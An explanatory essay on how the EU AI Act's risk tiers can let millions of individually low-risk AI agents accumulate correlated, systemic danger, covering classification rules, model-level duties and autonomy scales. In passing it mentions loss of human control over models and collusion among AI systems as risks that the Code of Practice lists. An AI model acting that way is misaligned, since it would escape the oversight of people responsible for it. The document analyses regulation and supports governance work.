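# How Low-Risk Classifications Can Let Autonomous AI Build Up Systemic Danger

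## Risk tiers, AI agents and the claim to be tested

Under many laws, legislators or regulators sort products by danger into risk tiers, legal categories that determine which duties apply. The lowest tiers usually carry few duties or none. Hardly anyone objects to this treatment of bandages and spam filters. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, are a harder case because millions of copies of a single agent can run at once.

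Suppose a personal assistant agent answers email and buys groceries. The provider's sales material and terms of service describe household errands, and it excludes sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. An assessor decides that the worst likely outcome is a rude reply or a wrong grocery order, and rates the agent low-risk. A year later, ten million copies are running on the same underlying model, ordering from the same few supermarkets and writing to one another's owners. The rating may still be right for each copy, but nobody has assessed the risk of all ten million together.

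The number is realistic, since more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that about a quarter of them use it daily and many connect it to their email or calendars (Сизов, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026). Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). In December, Meta opened the agent to users in the EU, according to the company's *Meet Muse* (2026). Muse serves here only to show scale, and the low risk rating applies to the imagined assistant, not to Muse.

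### Hazard and risk

A hazard is the inherent capacity of a substance, structure or activity to cause harm. Risk also depends on who or what could be harmed and how likely that is. A tank of chlorine is the same hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how reliable its valves are and who lives nearby. Black and Baldwin (2012) explain in *When risk-based regulation aims low* that regulators conventionally score a risk by multiplying the size of the possible harm by its probability. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in force since August 2024, similarly defines risk as a combination of probability and severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

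Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size gives an average loss, which doesn't show whether the losses happen together. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each copy of the assistant has a one in ten thousand chance, on any given day, of wrongly spending €100. The average loss is one cent per copy per day, or €100,000 a day across ten million copies. If the mistakes are independent, about a thousand households lose €100 every day, and a refund desk deals with it. Now suppose that every mistake comes from one fault in the shared model. Then, about once every 27 years on average, all ten million households lose €100 on the same day, a total of €1 billion. The average daily loss and the score of any single copy are the same in both cases, but the second is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause.

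### Why regulators use tiers

The simplest reason is that regulators are short of staff. *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) describes how regulators who follow a risk-based approach concentrate on the most serious threats to their objectives. Those threats tend to sit in a small share of firms, while most sites and activities pose lower ones. The AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce the AI Act, had 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, only two of which deal with rules for agents, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice for model providers wanted 200 people on implementation, which would still be too few to examine every shopping assistant in Europe.

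Writing rules case by case is also impractical. The US pipeline safety agency told the committee behind the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) that pipelines vary too much for it to find every local source of risk, and that rules fitted to each context would be extraordinarily costly even if they were possible. The agency instead required operators to look for their own risks, and risk tiers are another response to the same problem.

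The other reason is proportionality. The EU's legislators wanted the type and content of rules to match the intensity and scope of the risk, as set out in the European Commission's *Recital 26*. Heavy duties on a harmless product cost money without protecting anyone. Light regulation may also reduce compliance less than one would expect. Black and Baldwin cite research in which inspections had little effect on compliance, and longer gaps between visits made little or no difference to how fast it declined.

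Still, a tier depends partly on the regulator. In practice, Black and Baldwin write, "low risk" means "low priority". An agency with more money or a different set of firms might rank the same site higher. Incentives inside the agency also affect the ranking. Divisions talk up their own risks to win resources, and some agencies name only as many high risks as they have the resources to manage. Where fees rise with the tier, the need for income can lead an agency to place firms in higher tiers. The environmental regulators in their research disagreed about whether coal-fired power stations counted as low risk, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a low rating as a finding of safety.

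Regulators do not necessarily neglect low-priority risks, though. Black and Baldwin surveyed four environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland and found that, with some exceptions, officials used the same tools on lower risks as on higher ones, but less often or less intensively. Respondents thought their agencies were generally good at noticing when a risk changed, but many admitted that this was very hard and often happened only after a complaint. The officials were assessing their own agencies' work, and the more senior ones were less satisfied.

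### Three families of regime

The EU AI Act sorts AI uses into four risk levels, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* explains with examples. The top level covers banned uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as recruitment and lending, must meet strict requirements, including testing and human supervision. Chatbots are limited-risk, and their providers must mainly disclose that they are AI. Spam filters and video games are minimal-risk, and the Act adds no requirements for them. Here, "low-risk" means the bottom two levels. The level depends mainly on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products, have separate duties.

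Medical device law used risk tiers before the AI Act did. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts devices into three classes, from class I, which includes elastic bandages, to class III, which includes pacemakers. Most class III devices need approval before sale, while many class II devices need only a lighter review called clearance. The EU uses similar classes but splits class II in two. Both systems assign a class to a type of device with a stated use, and the AI Act's reliance on intended purpose follows the same tradition of product safety law.

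Industrial safety scales measure different things. A safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, applies to one protective function, such as the automatic valve that shuts off a boiler, and each higher level cuts the allowed probability of failure roughly tenfold. The hazard diamond that American firefighters read on the side of a tank rates the material inside from 0 to 4 for health, flammability and instability. These ratings measure hazard in the strict sense because they don't account for how likely a leak is. Quantity thresholds apply to a whole site. Under EU law on major accidents, an operator has heavier duties if its stock of dangerous substances passes a set tonnage.

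So these regimes differ in their unit of classification. A regulator may assign a tier to a system, a use, a site, a company or an activity, and which of these it chooses can determine the result. In Black and Baldwin's example, thousands of farmers each wash a little waste into a river when they clean their milking parlours. A regulator who rates each farm separately finds a very low risk every time, but one who rates the practice as a whole finds a huge risk from the same waste.

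Rating by activity also has a drawback. The environmental regulators mostly organised their work by activity because the legislation was structured that way, so one farm might receive several visits a year from different teams.

### What counts as an AI agent

AI agents have no settled definition. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI acknowledges this in a passage quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), but notes that agents commonly plan with some independence and act over several steps towards a goal the user sets. Gardhouse and colleagues add the use of outside tools and limited or intermittent human oversight. Together, these features give a workable definition: an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human supervision. Autonomy is the degree to which it acts without a person deciding or approving each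 step. An assistant that drafts a grocery order and waits for the user's approval has less autonomy than one that places and pays for the order without asking.

The AI Act has no category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them, so an agent's risk tier depends on the same tests as any other software's.

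Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent failed in a small domain. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing stock, setting prices and trying to make a profit. Claude found suppliers and judged demand sensibly, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who pushed for them, and offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blazer. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Models have improved a great deal since, so the episode is poor evidence about current competence. It still fairly illustrates the kind of agent a low rating is meant for, one whose mistakes lose its owner some money and cause some embarrassment.

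### The claim in four premises and a conclusion

The worry about ten million assistants can be set out as an argument.

1. Regulators assign tiers to single systems, according to the use the provider states.
2. The low tiers permit those systems to act autonomously with little oversight.
3. Many such systems together can cause harm that none of them would cause alone.
4. No other rule catches that harm.
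5. So sorting by tier can let systemic danger grow.

"Systemic" refers here to the working of a whole system, such as a market or a power grid.

Premise 1 is roughly true of the AI Act, with qualifications from draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. When several AI systems feed a decision, as when agents supply data to a decision-making system, the whole configuration counts as a single system for the high-risk test, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026). This would cover a team of agents connected to judge loan applications, but it would not obviously cover ten million assistants each making a separate decision about groceries. The draft also makes a low rating harder to obtain than the opening example might suggest. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its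 provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses throughout its documents, and that a bare disclaimer is not enough.

Premise 2 depends largely on what "little" means. *Risk levels*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists product suggestions and customer service chatbots among the applications with minimal rules or none. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation still apply to low-tier agents, as does other legislation. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), from the European Commission, records that interactive systems have also had to tell users they are dealing with AI since 2 August 2026. This disclosure does not limit how much an assistant may do unasked. The Act's human oversight requirements belong to the high-risk tier and start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so until then the tiers differ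 less in practice than they do in the Act's text.

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and there are precedents in other fields. Baldwin and Black describe how bank regulators before the financial crisis thought it enough to watch the stability of each bank, and missed the danger in the connections between banks. In its general guidance on the Act, the European Commission warns that a 0.1% error rate can have a significant impact across a large population, though it was writing about facial recognition in places such as train stations. Grocery agents may not behave like banks. Ten million independent mistakes would lead to many refund requests, but premise 3 holds only if something links the mistakes.

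Premise 4 looks the most open to challenge. Besides the rules for an assistant's tier, the AI Act may impose duties on the provider of the underlying model. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when designating it as posing systemic risk, and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the code of practice for such providers lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems as considerations, which is close to the worry about ten million assistants. However, the Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than usual, covering only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The combined effect of many errands run by a less advanced model may fall outside that definition. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, so this premise could become weaker or stronger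 even if the technology doesn't change.

The conclusion claims only that systemic danger *can* grow. One real gap in the rules would be enough to establish that, but it would not show how likely or how large the harm is, or that agents belong in a higher tier. Someone could accept all five lines and still think light tiers are correct, because the burden of regulating every errand-running agent as strictly as a medical implant would outweigh the danger it removes. Evidence will not settle this quickly. The Transportation Research Board's committee observed of pipelines and chemical plants that it is inherently difficult to judge rules meant to prevent rare catastrophes.

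### Misclassification and accumulation

People who complain that a dangerous product sat in a low tier may mean misclassification or accumulation. Misclassification is placing a single item in a lower tier than its own danger warrants. For example, if the grocery assistant's provider also sold it to employers for ranking job applicants but still described it as a household tool, even one copy in one personnel office would belong in the high-risk tier. Accumulation occurs when many items, each of which may be correctly rated low, together create a large risk. The ten million honestly described grocery assistants would be an example, if they are dangerous at all.

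A rough test is to imagine that only one copy of the item exists. If a well-informed assessor would still consider its tier too low, the rating is wrong, and the remedy is better initial assessment or reclassification, which means moving the item to another tier after the first rating. If the single copy is harmless, inspecting it more closely will find nothing, so a rule or an official has to cover the total. An aggregation rule adds up small quantities and applies stricter duties once the sum crosses a threshold, as with the tonnage limits for chemical sites. Regulators could also move a whole group of items to a higher tier, but every harmless member of the group would then face the stricter duties too.

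The distinction between the two faults depends on the unit of classification. A critic could say that the farm regulator misclassified the practice of washing out milking parlours, the regulator could reply that it rated every farm correctly, and both would be right. Always using the single item as the unit keeps the two terms distinct. A product can still have both faults, since an agent whose provider understates its uses can also be sold ten million times.

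## How the EU AI Act decides which AI agents are low-risk

Under the EU AI Act, an AI agent's provider, not an official, decides its risk tier before the agent goes on sale. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can review that decision later. The provider checks, in order, whether the agent is a regulated product or a safety component of one, whether its purpose is on a list of high-risk uses, whether an exemption applies, and whether the Act requires any disclosure to people.

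The Council adopted amendments to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The most detailed account of how to apply the Act's classification test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, before the amendments were adopted. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) advises companies that authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a provider who departs from it needs to document its reasons. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High Risk Guidelines*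 (2026). In early December, only the draft was available.

### Products and their safety components

Article 6(1) covers physical products and the software inside them. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the medical devices regulation, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product.

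The amendments narrowed what counts as a safety component. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience does not qualify, and those purposes cover most of what an errand-running agent does. There is an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. This exception depends on the consequences of failure, while most of the classification test depends on what the provider intends.

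A smart speaker with a built-in assistant is radio equipment, which is on the Annex I list. Under another change, however, a product no longer meets the condition if it needs an outside assessment only because of risks that don't affect health or safety, such as radio interference. Machinery is now largely outside the Act. By August 2028 the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery regulation, which will then cover products such as a factory robot with an AI safety system.

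### The list of high-risk uses

Most agents are not part of a regulated product, so their tier depends on Article 6(2) and the list in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named under each area make a system high-risk. The European Commission's draft describes the list as exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it by a special procedure.

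In the draft's examples, software that scores university applications is high-risk, but a chatbot that tells applicants about the entry requirements is not. Similarly, a tool that rates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but one that rates a company's from its balance sheet is not. Most of the high-risk list concerns decisions about individual people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a visa, so it probably covers few of the harms that build up across millions of trivial decisions.

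A system's risk tier depends on its intended purpose. The draft defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as falling outside that purpose, so it does not affect the tier. Actual use does not affect it either, because the provider must decide the tier before placing the system on the market, when no copies are in use. The provider may have a sales forecast, but nothing in the list requires one.

### Exemptions and the public register

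A system with a listed purpose can still avoid the high-risk tier through Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
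- prepares material for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The European Commission wants authorities to read these conditions narrowly. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" involves judgement, so software that does this isn't performing a procedural task. But a system that meets one condition needs no further assessment of whether it is dangerous, and the draft allows for some remaining risk.

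A system whose purpose is on the Annex III list cannot be exempted from the high-risk category if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour, preferences, reliability or similar traits. Profiling alone does not make a system high-risk, because the rule only removes an exemption that systems off the list don't need. For example, a personal assistant that works out which yoghurt its owner likes is probably profiling, but it needs no exemption because buying yoghurt is not on the list.

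A provider that claims an exemption must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in a public EU database. The European Union's amendments kept the registration duty, which the legislators call crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt or list the member states where they offer it, though they must still give the full assessment to national authorities on request. The database therefore shows the public which exemption a provider has claimed, but not the grounds for it.

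The database is of little use for errand-running agents because it covers only high-risk systems and those that would be high-risk without an exemption. The grocery assistant is in neither group, so its provider has nothing to register. The Act doesn't give authorities a list of such agents or a count of their copies.

### Disclosure duties and dates

Below the high-risk tier, Article 50 decides whether an agent is limited-risk or minimal-risk. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The Commission has published guidelines to help companies meet these duties, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems that reached the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking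 rule. Agents outside Article 50 are minimal-risk, a group that European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) labels "not regulated".

The disclosure duty protects people, but when one person's AI assistant negotiates a delivery slot with a supermarket's agent, there may be no person in the exchange to inform.

The high-risk requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

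A transitional rule also favours products that reach the market early. A system on sale before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, only the first unit has to be sold before the date. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment agent before 2 December 2027 can therefore sell any number of identical copies afterwards without meeting the requirements. This rule suits lifts, which take time and money to build, better than software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Its practical effect may be modest, however, because providers update agents often and replacing the underlying model would arguably count as a significant change.

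### One assistant under two descriptions

The grocery assistant can fall into two different tiers without any change to its code. Suppose the provider describes it as a household tool, and every document limits it to email and shopping and excludes job applications, credit decisions and the other listed uses. Alternatively, the provider could sell the same software as an all-purpose agent for home and work, with an advertisement that shows a café owner asking it to rank job applicants, even though the terms of service forbid high-risk uses.

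| Question | Household tool | All-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated product or safety component? | No | No |
| Purpose on the Annex III list? | No | Yes, recruitment |
| Exemption under Article 6(3)? | Not needed | No, because ranking applicants involves profiling |
| Disclosure duties under Article 50? | Yes | Yes |
| Tier | Limited-risk | High-risk, with requirements from 2 December 2027 |

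The clause in the terms of service does not help the all-purpose agent, because the advertisement promotes the use that the clause forbids. Removing the advertisement might not be enough. A general-purpose system still counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, and the European Commission's draft applies this particularly to systems that are capable of high-risk uses people are likely to try. A capable general agent is therefore high-risk by default, and its provider must narrow its description to qualify for the lower tier. This default is stricter than critics of the Act tend to assume.

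However, the provider can do this narrowing entirely on paper. To keep the household rating, the company must give up the café owners as customers, or at least stop advertising to them, and authorities can fine a provider that rated its system too low to avoid the requirements. These constraints help answer concerns about misclassification, but they don't address accumulation, because even if the household description is accurate, ten million copies of the agent will still order from the same supermarkets.

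The description also determines who is responsible for what a customer does with the system. If a café owner buys the household tool and turns it into a system for ranking job applicants, Article 25 can make the café owner the provider of a high-risk system. The company that sold the tool would normally have to help, which under the European Union's amendments includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the assistant in the low tier therefore leaves the café owner with all of a provider's obligations and no right under Article 25 to the information needed to meet them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may say how much a customer has to change a system before becoming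 its provider.

### Why many low-risk purposes stay low-risk

The rule that several connected systems count as one is meant to stop providers from splitting up a high-risk system to claim exemptions for its parts. For example, a provider could divide a recruitment tool into three agents, one to collect applications, one to extract qualifications and one to sort candidates, and then claim that each does clerical work. Under the European Commission's draft, the three are a single recruitment system, and any exemption for the individual parts no longer applies. The draft extends this to agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, provided those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

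Under that proviso, the ten million assistants combined are not high-risk. Each assistant's purposes are email and groceries, so the combination has the same two purposes, however many copies it includes, and neither is on the Annex III list. Combining systems can raise the tier only if the combination has a purpose that the parts lacked, as the combined recruitment agents do.

If all ten million assistants reacted to a rumour of a shortage by ordering rice on the same afternoon, the shops would run out. That would be a joint effect but not a joint purpose, because nobody designed the assistants to bring it about. The draft also refers to joint outputs that materially influence an individual decision, but a shop running out of rice is not a decision about any person.

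Another, more loosely worded passage in the draft denies the exemptions to any system that forms part of a complex interconnected system, "such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about purpose. Read literally, this would remove the exemption from a document-sorting module as soon as someone connected it to an agent. But it could only affect systems that have a listed purpose, because no others need an exemption.

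The legislators may have been right to stop there. Annex III is meant to protect people from significant harm by identifiable systems, and a list of uses is poorly suited to controlling quantities. Still, their choice means that the rule on combinations barely weakens premise 1 of the argument, that regulators rate single systems by their stated use.

### Software that steers home appliances

Critical infrastructure is the part of Annex III closest to systemic risk in the ordinary sense. It is listed because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic activity, so it is a useful example of how the Act treats many small devices acting together. Suppose the assistant's owners also let it control their car chargers and heat pumps, and it runs them when electricity is cheap.

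The electricity section of the European Commission's draft covers demand response, in which customers shift their consumption to suit the grid, and aggregation, in which a company pools many small customers and trades electricity on their behalf. A company that controls home appliances could therefore belong to the sector. But its software is unlikely to be rated high-risk, because two other conditions must also be met. A member state must have identified the company as a critical entity under a separate directive, and the software must be a safety component. The draft limits that term to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It excludes systems that merely improve efficiency or cut costs, which would rule out software that charges cars when power is cheap.

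The draft gives no example of software that steers home appliances, but its other electricity examples suggest that such software would not be high-risk either. It places demand forecasting outside the high-risk tier, along with systems that forecast grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes. The Commission acknowledges that an error in an imbalance forecast could mislead market players, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it excludes these systems because it sees no direct link between them and the potential harm. When harm comes from many small actions, the link to any one system is nearly always indirect, so a regulator who insists on a direct link will exclude most cases of accumulated harm before considering their size.

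The Act could support a different answer, because its definition of a safety component also covers anything whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The July amendments restate this in a separate paragraph. Software that controls millions of heat pumps might therefore qualify if one faulty update could switch them all at once and black out a region. But under the infrastructure chapter of the draft guidelines, a system is a safety component only if it performs one of six monitoring, preventive or protective functions. The draft came out before the amendments, so the final guidelines could differ, and an example about home appliances would be more useful than another about perimeter cameras. The company would still have to be a critical entity, which a maker of household assistants probably isn't.

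### Rules for the underlying model

Premise 4 was that no other rule catches the combined harm. Within the Act, the duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk are the most likely to catch it. These duties apply regardless of the risk tier of the products that run on the model.

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of companies that build on one another's products.

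The parts about reach and spread fit ten million assistants well, but the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is harder to meet. If only the best models can run a household's errands unsupervised, the danger from millions of them doing so arguably qualifies. But the standard rises as the best models improve. Once cheaper and older models can do the same job, the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced ones, even though the number of assistants has probably grown.

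In practice a simpler number does much of the work. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this figure by multiplying a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by the word fragments in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion fragments, that gives

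6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵,

which is just over the line. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite the total.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold than the EU, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption but outside California's definition. Any fixed threshold can also go out of date. If developers learn to get more capability from each operation, models that lawmakers would have wanted to include will fall below it.

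The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10²⁵. Under Annex XIII, it must consider the model's size, training data, kinds of input and output, and performance on tests, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. It must also consider the number of registered end users, which the tests for an agent's tier leave out, and the model's reach in the EU market. That reach is presumed to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A modest model behind ten million household assistants could qualify for designation partly because there are so many of them.

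After designation, the provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks, and most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. It specifies four risks that signatories must always examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

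A run on rice caused by AI assistants obeying their users is none of these risks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's reference to coordination failures gives a provider a reason to study the problem. But the Code leaves much of the judgement about whether the problem is serious enough to count as a systemic risk to the provider.

Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking the management of systemic risk (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These arrangements are borrowed from other safety-critical industries and look sensible, but they apply to a risk only after the provider has recognised it. The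 Code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard, because following it creates no presumption that the provider complies with the Act. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue that the EU designed the Act for conventional AI systems and that it suits agents poorly because it relies heavily on industry to regulate itself and gives the authorities too few resources. The July amendments do little to address these criticisms. They mention agentic AI only in a list of technology codes that assessment bodies use to describe their expertise, and this list does not affect any agent's tier.

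The reply is that agents don't need their own category because the rules apply to them through their models. One company trains the model behind millions of assistants, so one assessment can address a fault they all share. This is an advantage over inspecting assistants one by one, and it applies where correlated failure is most likely. The argument is much weaker for failures caused by how agents are deployed. A model's developer may not know that a dozen retailers have connected their agents to the same price feed, and the Act does not make the developer responsible for every product other companies build.

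The European Union's amendments narrow this blind spot in two situations. Where the same corporate group provides both the model and the agent, the AI Office now supervises both, with some exceptions, such as where a sectoral regulator is already responsible. The Office also supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, starting from the risk assessments that the platforms already carry out under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The legislators justified this by citing the platforms' reach and their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms", a concern close to the one about the ten million assistants. But a platform counts as very large only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An independent company that rents a model and sells its assistant to ten million households remains under national supervision, in a tier where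 its main duty under the Act is disclosure. For that company, premise 4 largely holds unless the provider of the underlying model has to assess systemic risk and chooses to look for this one.

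## Autonomy and how far the tiers measure it

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a low-risk household assistant has the same duties whether the assistant asks before every purchase or never asks. This supports premise 2, that the low tiers let agents act autonomously with little oversight. How much this matters depends on how much autonomy agents have in practice, and on whether they gain more after their providers have chosen a tier.

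### What autonomy is

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and separates it from capability. An agent whose developer makes it consult the user before every action has little autonomy even if it is very capable, while a weak agent left alone with a simple task can have a lot.

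Their "user" may itself be an AI system, so an agent that waits for a second agent's approval would count as supervised even if no person were watching either one. Counting only people as users makes more sense for judging risk to the public, because both agents may run on the same model and share its faults.

Autonomy also differs from access to tools. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can do almost nothing, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody checking it. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback can do more but is less autonomous.

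Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on autonomy and three other properties. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do. Goal complexity is how well it can split a goal into parts and balance them. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people. They give 3 out of 5 for autonomy to both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with tools. But AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy because it can only place stones on a simulated board, while Claude scores 3 because it can operate a computer. A Waymo driverless car scores 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but 2 for generality, because it only drives.

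Autonomy alone is therefore a poor measure of danger. It removes the person who might have stopped a mistake, but the other properties determine how bad the mistake can be.

### Five levels

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels, which they name after the user's role. The right-hand column applies them to the grocery assistant.

| Level | User's role | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
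| 1 | Operator | Suggests products while the user fills the basket |
| 2 | Collaborator | Fills part of the basket, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the week's shopping, asking about preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Does everything alone but asks before paying |
| 5 | Observer | Orders and pays, while the user can only read the log or switch it off |

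Other scales use the same numbers differently. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places some products already on sale at level 5. These claims can both be true because level 5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale means that a system can perform all tasks without oversight or control, whereas on Feng and colleagues' scale it means only that the user can't step in while the agent works. A law that used the term "level 5" would have to specify the scale.

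They would also need a way to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest having an agent attempt a set of tasks alone and rating it level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise, testers repeat the tasks with more and more help, starting with simple approvals, until the agent passes. This procedure finds the least help an agent needs, which is not quite the autonomy they set out to define. An agent that never asks for help and often fails would miss the level 5 rating, even though its owner has no say in what it does. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which is cheaper and safer than watching the agent work. Feng and colleagues object that code alone does not show how the user and the agent interact.

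### Autonomy under the AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", so it covers agents at every level, but an agent's level of autonomy does not affect its risk tier. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent's duties under EU law depend on its domain, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect.

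Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use. A person's review can only help a provider claim one of the exemptions for listed uses. This rule makes sense, because otherwise the provider of a recruitment agent could avoid the high-risk requirements by having its customers pay someone to click "approve" on every ranking. But the rule also means that a grocery agent stays low-risk after its provider removes the last confirmation button.

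Autonomy matters within the high-risk tier. Providers must make human oversight possible, and Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires them to consider the level of autonomy. Under Article 7, the Commission must also consider autonomy when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. But a provider whose agent has an unlisted purpose never has to assess the agent's autonomy.

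Some private schemes do sort agents by autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which covers agents that companies build for their own use, adopts Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly suggest periodic review for agents that automate a single task, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the agent for highly autonomous ones.

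### Machines that learn

EU machinery law sets stricter assessment rules for some products with self-evolving behaviour, a property close to autonomy. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) applies from 20 January 2027. An outside body must assess six categories of product, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. In the text as consolidated in May 2026, the other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machinery with such systems built in. An example might be a system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when someone comes near.

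The regulation also limits machines whose behaviour evolves and that work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not let such a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. It must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, and that data must be kept for a year. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable misuse, as well as hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in intended ways. For the grocery assistant, an equivalent limit might be a fixed list of shops and a spending cap that the software cannot raise.

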